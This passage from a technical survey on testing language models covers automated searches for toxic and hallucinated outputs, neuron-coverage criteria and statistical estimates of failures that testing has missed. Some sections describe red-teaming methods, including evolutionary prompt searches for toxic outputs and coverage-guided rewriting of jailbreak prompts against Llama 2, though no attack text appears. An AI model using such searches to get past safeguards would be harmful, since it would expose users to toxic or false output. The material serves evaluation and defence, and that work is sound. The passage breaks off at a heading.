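Testers could reuse the text mutations, the instruction and knowledge categories, and the claim-by-claim checks for a text-only model, but it is much less clear that they would find more failures. Most of the increase came from object questions, which need a picture. On knowledge questions, which are the closest to ordinary factual hallucination, the search over 1,024 combinations had little effect on three of the four models. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 19.2% to 18.3% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 25.7% to 23.5%. Qwen3-VL-8B's rate rose substantially, from 27.3% to 34.2%. The experiments also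 combined text and image mutations, so the effect of the text mutations alone is unknown.

### Severity against variety

A search can raise the total number of failures while narrowing their range. On GPT-5.2, the search over 1,024 combinations raised the hallucination rate for object questions from 23% to 59% but lowered it for instruction questions from 46% to 25%. Object errors grew from about 38% of all failures to about 70%. On unanswerable questions, the rate fell from 85.5% to 22.5%, perhaps because added constraints such as "use only what is visible" made the model more likely to decline to answer. A developer who looked only at the fuzzed questions would badly underestimate hallucination on unanswerable questions, so the original questions are worth keeping in the test suite.

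Suppose three searches each run 100 tests. Search A finds ten failures of one type. Search B finds four failures, each of a different type. Search C finds seven of one type and one each of three others. The "effective number" of types, which discounts rare ones, is

$$N=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of failures that belong to type $i$.

| Search | Failures | Types | Effective number of types |
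|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |
| C | 10 | 4 | 2.6 |

A found ten failures of one type, while B found four failures, each of a different type. If A's failures are all the same insult in different words, one repair might remove all ten, while B's results give the developer four separate problems to fix. But if A found serious threats and B found only mild rudeness, the developer may need A's result more urgently. Neither the number of failures nor the number of types measures severity, and a score alone does not direct a search toward other types of failure once it keeps finding the same one, as A did.

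Archives combine both aims by keeping the worst output in each cell of a grid of categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation*, tried to do the same without fixing the categories in advance. Their version of ToxSearch groups similar prompts into species of up to 25, and a new prompt competes only within its own species. In five runs of each method, the species version reached a peak toxicity of 0.73, compared with 0.47 for ordinary ToxSearch, and covered more topics.

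A later comparison did not reproduce that advantage in peak toxicity. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Shelar and Desell, 2026) compared both versions with RainbowPlus, which uses an archive, over seven runs of about 1,000 tests each. Peak toxicity did not differ significantly among the three, and the species version had the lowest median. A real difference could easily go undetected in so few runs, but the earlier gain now looks at least partly due to luck.

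Their two measures of variety also disagreed. Among each run's 50 highest-scoring prompts, RainbowPlus had the largest average distance between prompts, while the species version had more clusters than RainbowPlus. The clustering method counts a cluster only where at least three prompts lie close together. Fifty completely unrelated prompts would have a very large average distance but no clusters, so average distance seems the better measure of variety. Both measures describe only the prompts, and different prompts can still produce the same insult.

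### Exploiting the classifier

Oracle errors are more serious when the oracle also guides the search. Suppose one prompt produces a real insult that scores 0.6, and another produces a history lesson that quotes an old slur to condemn it and scores 0.7. In a fixed test suite, the history lesson would be a single false alarm. But EvoTox would drop the first prompt and use its remaining rounds to rephrase the second, so most of its later findings could be false alarms of the same kind.

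Refusals can also score too high, because a model may repeat offensive material while declining to discuss it. The species version of ToxSearch multiplies the score of any refusal it recognizes by 0.85. This penalty may be too small, because a refusal that scored 0.60 would still count as 0.51 and outrank a real insult at 0.50.

Corbo and colleagues treat Perspective's score as the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean severe toxicity. Crude swearing can be clearly toxic without being especially harmful, while a calm argument for stripping a minority of its rights may be much worse and score lower. A search that maximizes the score will probably favor swearing over such arguments.

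Over many tests, a scoring error is also likely, even if each one is rare. If each answer has a 2% chance of getting too high a score, the chance of at least one such error in 50 tests is about 64%. When this happens, EvoTox's basic version keeps the prompt that produced the answer until a rephrasing matches its score, which may never happen.

A search can raise the hallucination score by making answers longer. Zhou and colleagues note that their main measure penalizes wordy answers and that longer prompts often lead to longer answers. Their mutations lengthen prompts considerably, so some of the measured increase may come from answer length.

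The clinicians rated EvoTox's evolved answers highly toxic, which is the best evidence that a search doesn't inevitably exploit its classifier's mistakes. But each EvoTox session had only 50 tests, and a longer search has more chances to find them. A tester can guard against this by rerunning the final prompts several times, scoring the new answers with a classifier that the search never used, and having people read a sample. Users of EvoTox and ToxSearch will need a different classifier anyway once Jigsaw closes Perspective, and it would be sensible to choose two, one to guide the search and one to check what it finds.

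## Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A coverage score helps a developer decide whether a test suite is good enough only if suites with higher coverage tend to find more failures than equally large suites with lower coverage. Researchers have long argued about whether they do, first for ordinary programs and then for neural networks. For language models, there is little evidence, and it is mostly discouraging.

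### The argument for coverage

The case for coverage has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A failure occurs only when the system enters certain internal states, and tests can reach those states.
2. The units of the coverage criterion separate the states that lead to failures from the states that don't.
3. Therefore, of two test suites of the same size, the one that covers more units will find more failures.

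The premise about reachable states holds for code, because a test suite can't expose a fault in a line it never runs. It holds almost as well for a language model, which computes its output from its activations. The exception is random sampling. In the Canberra example, the model's internal state just before it names the capital is the same on every run, and only the random draw determines whether a run passes or fails.

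The premise about separation is much weaker. It doesn't always hold even for code, as the function that decodes web addresses showed: its faulty line ran without trouble on "%20" and crashed on "100%". For language models the problem is worse. Suppose a model has four neurons, which respond to countries, cities, short answers and cooking. (Real neurons are rarely this tidy.) A true and a false answer to the question about Australia might produce these activations:

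| Answer | Countries | Cities | Short answers | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "Sydney" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, both answers cover the same three neurons. Coverage is 75% whether the model is right or wrong.

A test suite with higher coverage can find fewer failures. Suppose one suite has 75% coverage and asks for the capitals of Australia and Turkey. The model answers "Sydney" and "Istanbul", which are both wrong. Another suite has 100% coverage and asks for the capital of Australia and a soup recipe. The model gets only the capital wrong, so this suite finds one failure instead of two.

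Covering more units makes failures more likely to turn up only if failures are more common in the regions that a low-coverage suite neglects. If 1% of prompts fail in every region, 1,000 tests will find ten failures on average, whether the tests all come from one region or from a hundred. Spreading the tests out would probably still find more *kinds* of failure, which is a separate and reasonable argument for coverage.

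*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) gives some reason to doubt that failures are confined to particular regions of the space that neuron-level criteria divide up. In its preliminary experiments, adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong) appeared throughout that space, while natural inputs were very sparse. The paper suggests that earlier successes credited to high coverage came mostly from searching for adversarial examples.

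### The problem of suite size

A larger test suite usually covers more units and also finds more failures. Coverage and failures will therefore rise together even if coverage itself makes no difference.

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, measured how closely coverage is related to fault detection in code. They drew 31,000 random test suites from five large Java programs, with 1,000 suites at each of several sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests. They used mutants as the faults and counted the share that each suite detected. A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate change, such as a negated condition.

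When Inozemtseva and Holmes ignored suite size, coverage predicted this share very well, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of how closely two rankings agree) between 0.79 and 0.95. When they compared only suites of the same size, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time, a library for handling dates, it dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it dropped from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of code coverage did no better than statement coverage. They concluded that low coverage can reveal undertested parts of a program, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is effective.

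Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this method, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020), which argues that suite size is not a confounding variable. Developers write tests for a purpose, such as checking a new feature, and the number of tests follows from that purpose rather than being chosen in advance and filled with random tests. Size and coverage are also so closely related that holding size fixed removes much of the variation in coverage, which weakens the correlation between coverage and faults found, whether or not coverage helps find them. Gopinath had earlier led a study of 250 Java projects in which statement coverage correlated strongly with the detection of mutants, and adding suite size did not improve the prediction.

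Chen and colleagues also show that some correlations have a low ceiling. A suite either detects a particular fault or misses it. If a share $p$ of the suites detects the fault, and coverage follows a normal distribution, the highest possible correlation between the two is

$$r_{\max}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi p(1-p)}}\;e^{-z^2/2},$$

where $z$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $p$. The ceiling is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do. In one of their examples, 23 of 6,068 available tests detect a fault. Random suites containing a tenth of the tests detect it 91% of the time, so even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.56, which a reader could easily mistake for a moderate one.

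This ceiling doesn't explain the 2014 result, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured the share of many thousands of mutants detected, not a single yes or no. The objection that nobody builds suites of a fixed size is stronger, but it applies less well to language models. Each answer takes time to generate and judge, so testers can often run only a fixed number of prompts, which they may well draw from a larger collection. They need to know whether 1,000 prompts chosen for coverage will find more failures than 1,000 chosen at random.

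### The same dispute over neurons

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) is an early study of neuron-level criteria, and its title states its main finding. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks that classified images or steered cars. Every suite had 100 images, so size could not explain the results.

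The researchers made the images with two standard adversarial attacks, which alter a picture slightly until the network gets it wrong. They added a term to the attacks that rewards spreading activations evenly over a layer, which raises neuron coverage. They compared each suite's coverage at four thresholds with the share of its images that fooled the network. Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Suites with higher coverage also tended to have less natural images.

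This result follows partly from the study's design. An attack that pursues two goals will usually do worse at each, and the average success rate fell from 65% with no reward for even activations to 35% with the largest reward. The study is therefore better evidence against maximizing neuron coverage than against measuring it. Harel-Canada and colleagues likewise warn against making neuron coverage the objective when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

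Kim and colleagues instead object to judging a coverage criterion by whether adversarial examples raise it, arguing that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are separate properties. A suite made up entirely of edge cases may find many failures while covering little, and one failing test covers less than a thorough suite in which every test passes. This is a fair point, but if a suite with higher coverage need not find more failures, a developer needs some other reason to believe that a high score makes a model safer to release.

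### Errors compared with harmless noise

*Antidote or Placebo*, by Ren and colleagues, reports the most thorough test on language models. It compares seven coverage criteria: plain neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, causal coverage, NLC, and NLC+, a version of NLC that ignores tests that would lower the score. The models range from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to Llama 2, with 7 billion.

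Ren and colleagues examined whether coverage changes with errors, text variety and category balance, and whether it helps a tool generate failing inputs. They counted misclassified texts and degraded translations or summaries as errors, but did not test for hallucination or toxicity.

To study errors, researchers started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it misclassified. On Llama 2, adding copies made with one character-level attack raised boundary coverage from 45.0% to 67.5%. Several earlier studies had treated a rise like this as evidence that a coverage criterion can detect errors.

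Ren and colleagues then added a control that makes the result look very different. They made another 5,000 altered copies that the model still classified correctly, which they call noise. In one example, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. Changing "How" to "Htow" or "medicine" to "medicwne" gives the model unfamiliar text, but only the second change makes it answer wrongly.

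The table shows how many percentage points each kind of copy added to coverage. Decoder-only models, such as Llama 2, write text token by token, as chatbots do. Encoder-only models, such as BERT, process text but don't write it. Encoder-decoder models, such as T5, have one part that processes text and another that writes it.

| Criterion | Decoder-only: noise | Decoder-only: errors | Encoder-only: noise | Encoder-only: errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: errors |
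|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| k-multisection, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| Strong activation | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causal | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

In decoder-only models, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 points with noise and 22.1 with errors, so nearly all of the increase came from adding unfamiliar text. In encoder-decoder models, noise raised boundary coverage more than errors did. On average across all criteria, settings and model types, noise raised coverage about 95% as much as errors did.

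The paper's summary figures differ between its abstract, introduction and results, so it is safest to rely on the results tables. The average gap between errors and noise is tiny in every version, at both 0.28% and 0.32% in the text of the results and 0.23 percentage points when calculated from the table.

The gap is probably not just chance, since it was statistically significant in 16 of the 33 combinations of setting and model type. It was also large in relative terms in a few cases. In decoder-only models, errors raised plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold by about twice as much as noise did, and causal coverage by about six times as much. This is the best evidence in the study that a criterion's units can distinguish failing states from sound ones, and it comes from the type of model that chatbots use.

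Even so, the attacks kept altering a text until the model got it wrong, so the failing copies may contain more changes than the noisy ones. More changes could raise coverage whether or not they caused an error. Comparing copies with the same number of changed words would show which explanation is right.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Coverage did much better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared 5,000 different texts with 5,000 made by repeatedly altering a few texts, and with a larger suite made the same way. They expected coverage to be highest for the different texts, lower for the large repetitive suite and lowest for the small one. By their scoring, this order held in 44 of 55 comparisons, though one of the 44 looks like a mistake because the large repetitive suite scored slightly higher than the different texts. On Llama 2, boundary coverage was 45.0%, 36.2% and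 26.3%, in that order. The suites with the highest and lowest coverage were the same size, so size can't account for the difference between them.

An experiment on category balance compared coverage from 2,500 texts in one category, 5,000 texts in the same category, and 5,000 texts split between two categories. Coverage increased in that order, as expected, in 30 of 33 comparisons. On Llama 2, boundary coverage was 31.3%, 32.7% and 45.0%, so doubling the number of texts raised it only slightly, while adding a second category raised it much more.

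A tester could reasonably use these criteria to notice that a suite is repetitive, though Kim and colleagues would dispute some of the scoring. Ren and colleagues took the expected order for varied and repetitive suites from the work that introduced NLC, and Kim and colleagues argue that this order isn't inherent to the suites. Two inputs that look nearly identical to a person may produce very different activations, so a suite that seems repetitive to its author may produce varied activations.

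Variety is also no guarantee of failures. Five thousand easy questions on five thousand subjects would probably score well and might find nothing.

### Criteria that fall when tests expose errors

Because NLC measures variance, it can fall as a test suite grows. Adding errors to the original texts lowered the score in every reported comparison on Llama 2, BERT and T5. For Llama 2 on the classification tasks, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177, depending on the attack.

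Suppose a neuron's activations over $n$ tests have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A new test with activation $x$ lowers the variance whenever

$$|x-\mu|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}.$$

(The paper prints the fraction upside down, which makes little difference for large suites.) Any test within about one standard deviation of the average therefore lowers that neuron's contribution, even if it exposes a serious error. A developer who kept only the tests that raised NLC could discard the ones that found failures.

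NLC+, which depends on the order of the tests, gave mixed results. On BERT, it rose from 0.672 to 0.707 with the errors from one attack and fell to 0.655 with those from another.

### The gain from guided mutation

In their fuzzing experiment, Ren and colleagues produced 10,000 altered texts for classification with each method.

| Guidance | Failing inputs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None (random mutation) | 1,589 |
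| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

Using all three criteria raised the failure rate by 4.56 percentage points (the figure in the introduction is 3.35). For translation and summarization, BLEU, a score for word overlap with a reference text, fell by 7.11% with random mutation and 10.65% with all three criteria.

Plain neuron coverage found only 15 more failures than random mutation, which is well within chance variation. The gain from all three criteria is too large to attribute to chance, but coverage may not be the cause. The random method apparently altered only the original texts, while the guided methods put some altered texts back in the queue and altered them again. The guided methods' inputs could therefore contain several changes instead of one.

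The benefit of combining criteria is also hard to explain. Under the usual definitions, any input that raises strong activation coverage also raises boundary coverage, because boundary coverage counts the same upper limits plus the lower ones. Adding strong activation coverage to boundary coverage therefore shouldn't change which inputs the tool keeps. The extra failures must come from adding plain neuron coverage, which achieved almost nothing on its own, or from chance. As with LeCov, a baseline that queued random inputs at the same rate would help show which.

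### Telling attack prompts from normal ones

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) report a result more favourable to coverage in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*. They studied jailbreak prompts on four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 ordinary instructions, then either added 500 prompts of another kind or replaced 500 of the originals with them. Replacing prompts is more informative because it keeps the test suite the same size.

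This is how neuron coverage changed after each swap, relative to the original suite and averaged over the four models:

| Replacement for 500 ordinary prompts | Attention layers | Feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases of ordinary prompts | −4.0% | −3.6% |
| Direct harmful requests | −0.1% | −1.2% |
| Attack prompts | +10.7% | −0.5% |

Attack prompts raised coverage considerably in the attention layers. But the direct harmful requests, which ask for the same things without the attack wording, left it almost unchanged. The obvious explanation is that coverage responded to the unusual templates and instructions in the attacks. Zhou and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the effect in models without safety training. They had no control group of harmless prompts in the same templates, which would have served the purpose that noise served for Ren and colleagues. (RACC's padded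 suites leave the same question open, since their harmless prompts were on unrelated subjects.)

Zhou and colleagues also built a detector for attack prompts. For each prompt, they counted the active neurons in each attention layer, which gives 12 numbers for the smallest model. They trained a small classifier on the counts from 2,500 normal and 2,500 attack prompts. Its accuracy averaged 93.61% over three models, and it did much better than the existing methods they compared it with. A company could use such a detector to screen incoming prompts.

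But the detector's ability to recognize a kind of input doesn't show that a test suite is adequate. The detector classifies prompts one at a time, while adequacy depends on what the whole suite leaves out. If a tester wrote 500 versions of a single attack, the detector might recognize all of them, but the suite would still have tested only one attack.

The detector's labels also describe the prompts, not the answers, so an attack prompt counts as an attack even if the model refuses it. The mismatch is worse for hallucination because Zhou and colleagues used the 817 misconception questions in TruthfulQA as examples of normal prompts. The detector therefore counted as correct whenever it labelled one of these questions normal, even if the model would have answered it falsely, so it could not help a tester find hallucinations.

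### False and toxic outputs at equal suite size

None of these studies ran the direct test, which would compare test suites of the same size but different coverage by counting the false or toxic outputs each one finds. LeCov's guided fuzzer had higher success rates than random queueing, but that experiment compared search methods rather than finished test suites, and some of the failures it counted may have been false alarms.

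A small experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes closest for harmful outputs. They started with five jailbreak prompts for Llama 2 and had GPT-4 rewrite them over five rounds. One method carried forward the rewrites that added most to coverage, while the other chose at random. Each produced 250 prompts. In the fifth round, the published counts are 32 successful attacks for the guided method and 12 for the random one. (If the counts are for each round and not running totals, the overall figures are 92 and 31.)

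Coverage may not explain all of the guided method's apparently large advantage. The guided method was already ahead by 6 to 2 after the first round, when both methods should only have rewritten the starting prompts, so choosing by coverage could not yet have made a difference. That early lead was presumably luck, and some of it may have carried over into later rounds. A successful jailbreak also means only that the model complied, not that its output was toxic or false.

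A proper test would not be very hard to run on an open model. A researcher could collect answers to 10,000 prompts, have people check the ones that an automated judge flags, and then draw many suites of 500 prompts from them. If 1% of the answers are failures, each suite will contain five on average, but the number will commonly range from one to nine by chance. Comparing two suites would therefore show almost nothing, so the researcher would need hundreds. Some should be chosen for high or low coverage, because random suites of the same size tend to have similar coverage. The researcher would also have to account for answer length, because longer answers could raise both coverage and failures.

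## Estimating the failures that testing has not seen

A developer can't work out from a coverage score how often users will meet failures that the tests missed. A probability expresses adequacy more directly. For example, the developer might call a test suite adequate if the chance that the next conversation contains a new type of failure is below one in 10,000.

A tester can estimate this probability from the test results, without access to the model's internals. The main requirement is that each test is an independent draw from the same distribution as the conversations after release, which in practice means sampling from real traffic. Prompts that a tester chose because they were difficult or raised coverage don't meet this requirement.

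### When no test has failed

Suppose a model fails in a share $p$ of conversations. The chance that $n$ independent conversations all pass is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after $n$ passes, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no failures in 10,000 conversations can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. That still allows up to 30,000 failures in 100 million conversations. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million conversations without a failure.

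Small test suites can miss failures at the rates developers now report. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.4 Thinking produces 466 harassment violations per million outputs. At that rate, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain no violations about 63% of the time.

The tests also have to be independent. If a tester writes 100 questions and rewords each one 100 times, the 10,000 tests may be worth little more than 100 independent ones, for which the limit is 3%.

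The rule of three limits the total failure rate. A tester may also want a limit for each type of failure on a list, such as threats or invented medical advice. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, give a simple version. If the list has $M$ types, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ every type that the tests never showed has a rate of at most about

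$$\frac{\ln(M/\alpha)}{n}.$$

For 100 types and 95% confidence, this is $7.6/n$. It is higher than $3/n$ because, with 100 types, it is more likely that the tests missed at least one of them by chance. $M$ has to include the types that the tests found. If it counted only the missing ones, the data would determine how many types the limit has to cover, and the guarantee would fail.

Developers can also use the formula to decide when to stop testing. A developer who wants every unseen type on the list to be rarer than one in 100,000 needs about 760,000 conversations. However, the formula requires a list of known length. Colombi and colleagues prove that if the number of types is unlimited, no useful limit can be fixed before looking at the data, so they derive limits that depend on how often each observed type appeared.

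### The Good-Turing estimate

After some tests fail, the developer will also want to know about types of failure that haven't appeared yet. The missing mass is the probability that the next draw belongs to a type not yet observed. Alan Turing found a way to estimate it while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, describes the estimate as a leave-one-out calculation. Take one conversation out of the sample and check whether the others include its type. If they don't, this conversation would have been a discovery had it come last. This happens exactly when its type appears once in the whole sample. If $f_1$ is the number of types seen once, the share of draws that would have been discoveries is therefore

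$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The result can also be derived exactly, for averages over many samples. Suppose type $i$ has probability $p_i$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n+1$ draws is $(n+1)\,p_i(1-p_i)^n$, because any of the $n+1$ draws could be the one that shows it. Adding up all the types and dividing by $n+1$ gives the identity in *Forking* (2026):

$$\frac{E[f_1(n+1)]}{n+1}=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

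The right-hand side is the expected missing mass after $n$ draws, since type $i$ contributes $p_i$ whenever all $n$ draws miss it. A tester has $n$ draws, not $n+1$, so they use $f_1/n$. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), this estimate is too high on average, by at most $1/n$.

Suppose a tester samples 10,000 conversations and finds 14 failures of nine types, with at most one failure in each conversation:

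| Type of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong date for a real event | 4 |
| Invented court case | 2 |
| Insult aimed at the user | 2 |
| Six other types | 1 each |

The next failure has about a 6/14, or 43%, chance of being a new type, and the next conversation has about a 6/10,000, or 0.06%, chance of containing a new type of failure. At that rate, 100 million conversations would contain about 60,000 failures of types not seen in testing. The total failure rate of 14 in 10,000 implies about 140,000 failures, so a developer who perfectly repaired all nine known types would still leave more than 40% of the failures in place.

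The 60,000 cases are individual conversations. They could all belong to one fairly common type that the sample missed by bad luck, or to thousands of very rare types, and the developer would probably respond differently in each situation.

The estimate is also rough because six is a small count. Samples averaging anywhere from about 2 to 13 such types could plausibly produce six, so the number of cases might be anywhere from about 20,000 to 130,000.

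### Merging and splitting types

The estimate depends on what counts as a type. The table shows three ways to group the same 14 failures.

| Grouping | Types | Types seen once | Chance the next failure is new | New-type failures in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or toxic | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| The nine types above | 9 | 6 | 43% | 60,000 |
| Every failure its own type | 14 | 14 | 100% | 140,000 |

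The model and its outputs are the same in all three rows. With the broadest grouping, the developer could accurately report that testing had probably found every type of failure, but only because that grouping has just two types.

In practice, two failures can be treated as the same type if one repair would probably remove both. The missing mass then estimates how often users will meet a problem that nobody has started to fix. The tester should settle this rule before looking at the failures, because someone could otherwise merge types to lower the estimate. False alarms can also inflate the estimate, since an oracle's odd mistakes often look like types seen once. If three of the six types seen once were false alarms, the estimate would fall by half.

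Software could group failures by similarity instead, but similar groups often overlap. Yi shows that leave-one-out estimates can handle this overlap when they estimate how much probability lies near the types seen exactly once, twice or any other fixed number of times. The similarity rule still has to be fixed in advance, and the result doesn't extend to the probability of meeting something unlike anything seen so far, which is what a developer wants to know before release.

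### Software testing as species discovery

Ecologists use the same estimate to judge how many species a survey has missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), short for "software testing and analysis as discovery of species", introduced it to fuzzing. A test input corresponds to a captured animal, and its species can be the path it takes through the program, the crash it causes, or both.

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads image files. The first day's results show how the method works.

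| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs generated | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths seen once | 447 | 95 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1.6 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row needs an estimate of the total number of species. If $S$ is the number observed and $f_2$ is the number seen twice, the estimated total for a large sample is

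$$\hat S=S+\frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}.$$

In the example with nine types of failure, two types appeared twice, so the estimated total is $9+36/4=18$. The tester has found about half the types, although the other half appear in only 0.06% of conversations. When many types are very rare, it is safer to treat this total as a minimum.

Böhme found that the time since the last new type appeared, though simpler to use, is a very unreliable basis for an estimate. Estimates based on it could change by up to four orders of magnitude within seconds, while the Good-Turing estimate changed smoothly.

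AFL found no crashes in libjpeg-turbo. Böhme argues that the chance of a new species is then an upper bound on the chance of a crash, because any input that crashes the program must belong to a species not yet seen. This is less reassuring for language models, which can fail on topics they have already been tested on. Suppose a tester uses topics as species, samples 10,000 conversations without finding a failure, and sees every topic at least twice. The estimated chance of a new topic is zero. But if the model gave a false answer in one conversation in 10,000, always on familiar topics, such a sample would contain no failures 37% of the time. The rule of three doesn't depend on topics and allows a failure rate of up to 0.03%, so it is the better choice when nothing has failed.

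Böhme's framework also requires that the same input always belongs to the same species, which isn't true of a model that samples its tokens. He suggests treating any random choices as part of the input, so that a draw is a prompt together with the random numbers used to answer it. The calculation then works as before. More seriously, the estimate applies only to inputs the fuzzer can produce. If a fuzzer mutates English questions, its results can't be used to estimate failures in Hindi.

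### When the fuzzer adapts

The calculations so far assume that each type keeps the same probability throughout testing. A coverage-guided fuzzer breaks this assumption by design, because mutating a discovery makes similar discoveries more likely. In Böhme's run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after nearly six hours, but then AFL suddenly found many more.

Böhme expected this bias to fade as discoveries became rarer, but in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates were systematically and substantially too low for fuzzers that adapt. A tester who stopped when the estimated risk reached an acceptable level might have needed a run orders of magnitude longer for the actual risk to reach that level.

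Searches for toxic outputs adapt even more strongly. EvoTox writes each round of prompts from the most successful prompt so far, so the types seen once in its first 50 tests are a poor basis for predicting what the next prompt will find. A tester can avoid this problem by using the adaptive search to find failures to repair, and a separate random sample, left unadjusted during testing, to make the estimate. Failures from the search should not be counted in that estimate.

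The Good-Turing estimate can also be wrong when one test reveals several new types. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program whose 100th test enters a long unexplored branch. The number of code units seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 tests gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach at least one unit seen exactly once. Three of the 100 tests do, so the estimate is 3%.

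Long answers from a language model raise the same problem. If one invented biography had contained four of the six types seen once in the earlier example, only three conversations would have contained such a type, and the estimate would have fallen from 6 to 3 in 10,000.

On eight real programs, with a fuzzer that didn't adapt, Lee and Böhme's method had a median error one-fifth that of the ordinary estimate. When no type has appeared exactly once, they use a count of one so that the estimate is never zero. Results were much worse with an adaptive fuzzer, where their method was typically too high by a factor of about 30 and one existing method was too low by a factor of more than 2,000. Overestimating wastes testing time, but underestimating could lead people to approve a release they would otherwise have rejected.

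### A bound for users

A fuzzer's estimate predicts what the fuzzer will find next, which may have little to do with what users will encounter. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore applies the same ratio, $f_1/n$, to problems that users encounter during a trial period. It calls this ratio a conservative upper bound on the probability that a user will encounter a defect that testing missed.

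They imagine that every type seen once came from a reservoir of endlessly many, vanishingly rare types. If the reservoir has a total probability of $p_R$, and each other type $i$ has a probability of $p_i$ and appeared $n_i$ times, the likelihood of the sample is proportional to

$$p_R^{\,f_1}\prod_i p_i^{\,n_i}.$$

This is largest when $p_R=f_1/n$. In reality, some types seen once are ordinary types that appeared only once by chance. These have already been discovered, so $f_1/n$ is too high on average.

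The words "on average" matter here. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas simulated a product with 20 equally common defects and compared the estimate with the true probability of encountering an undiscovered defect.

| Draws | Average estimate | Average true value | Samples in which the estimate was at least the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 29.3% | 27.7% | 53% |
| 50 | 8.1% | 7.7% | 57% |
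| 100 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 89% |

With 25 draws, the true value was higher than the upper bound in 47% of samples. A developer has only one sample, and so would have little better than an even chance of getting a bound that holds. The bound did better with 100 draws, mainly because most of those samples included all 20 defects, leaving nothing to underestimate. Language models probably have many rare failures, so a tester is unlikely to find them all.

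Bounds that hold in 95% of samples do exist, but they can be very wide. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* quotes one that works for any distribution. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the gap between the estimate and the true missing mass is at most

$$\frac1n+2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

For 10,000 conversations and 95% confidence, this is about 5.1 percentage points, or roughly 85 times the estimate of 0.06% in the worked example.

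The total failure rate gives a much better limit, because failures of new types can't outnumber all failures. After 14 failures in 10,000 conversations, the tester can be 95% confident that the total rate is below about 0.22%. The developer could therefore report a best estimate of 60,000 new-type failures in 100 million conversations and an upper limit of about 220,000.

The method also needs a record of every encounter. Public bug lists usually contain one entry per defect, however many users encountered it, so every type appears once and the ratio is 1. A list of user complaints about a chatbot would have the same problem if staff removed the duplicates. Because public bug lists usually omit repeat encounters, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested their method only on simulated data. They also point out that the method gives a crash and a cosmetic glitch equal weight, and that each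 estimate applies only to the version tested. A developer who retrains a model to remove known failures needs a new sample, because the training may have introduced others.

### Blind-spot mass

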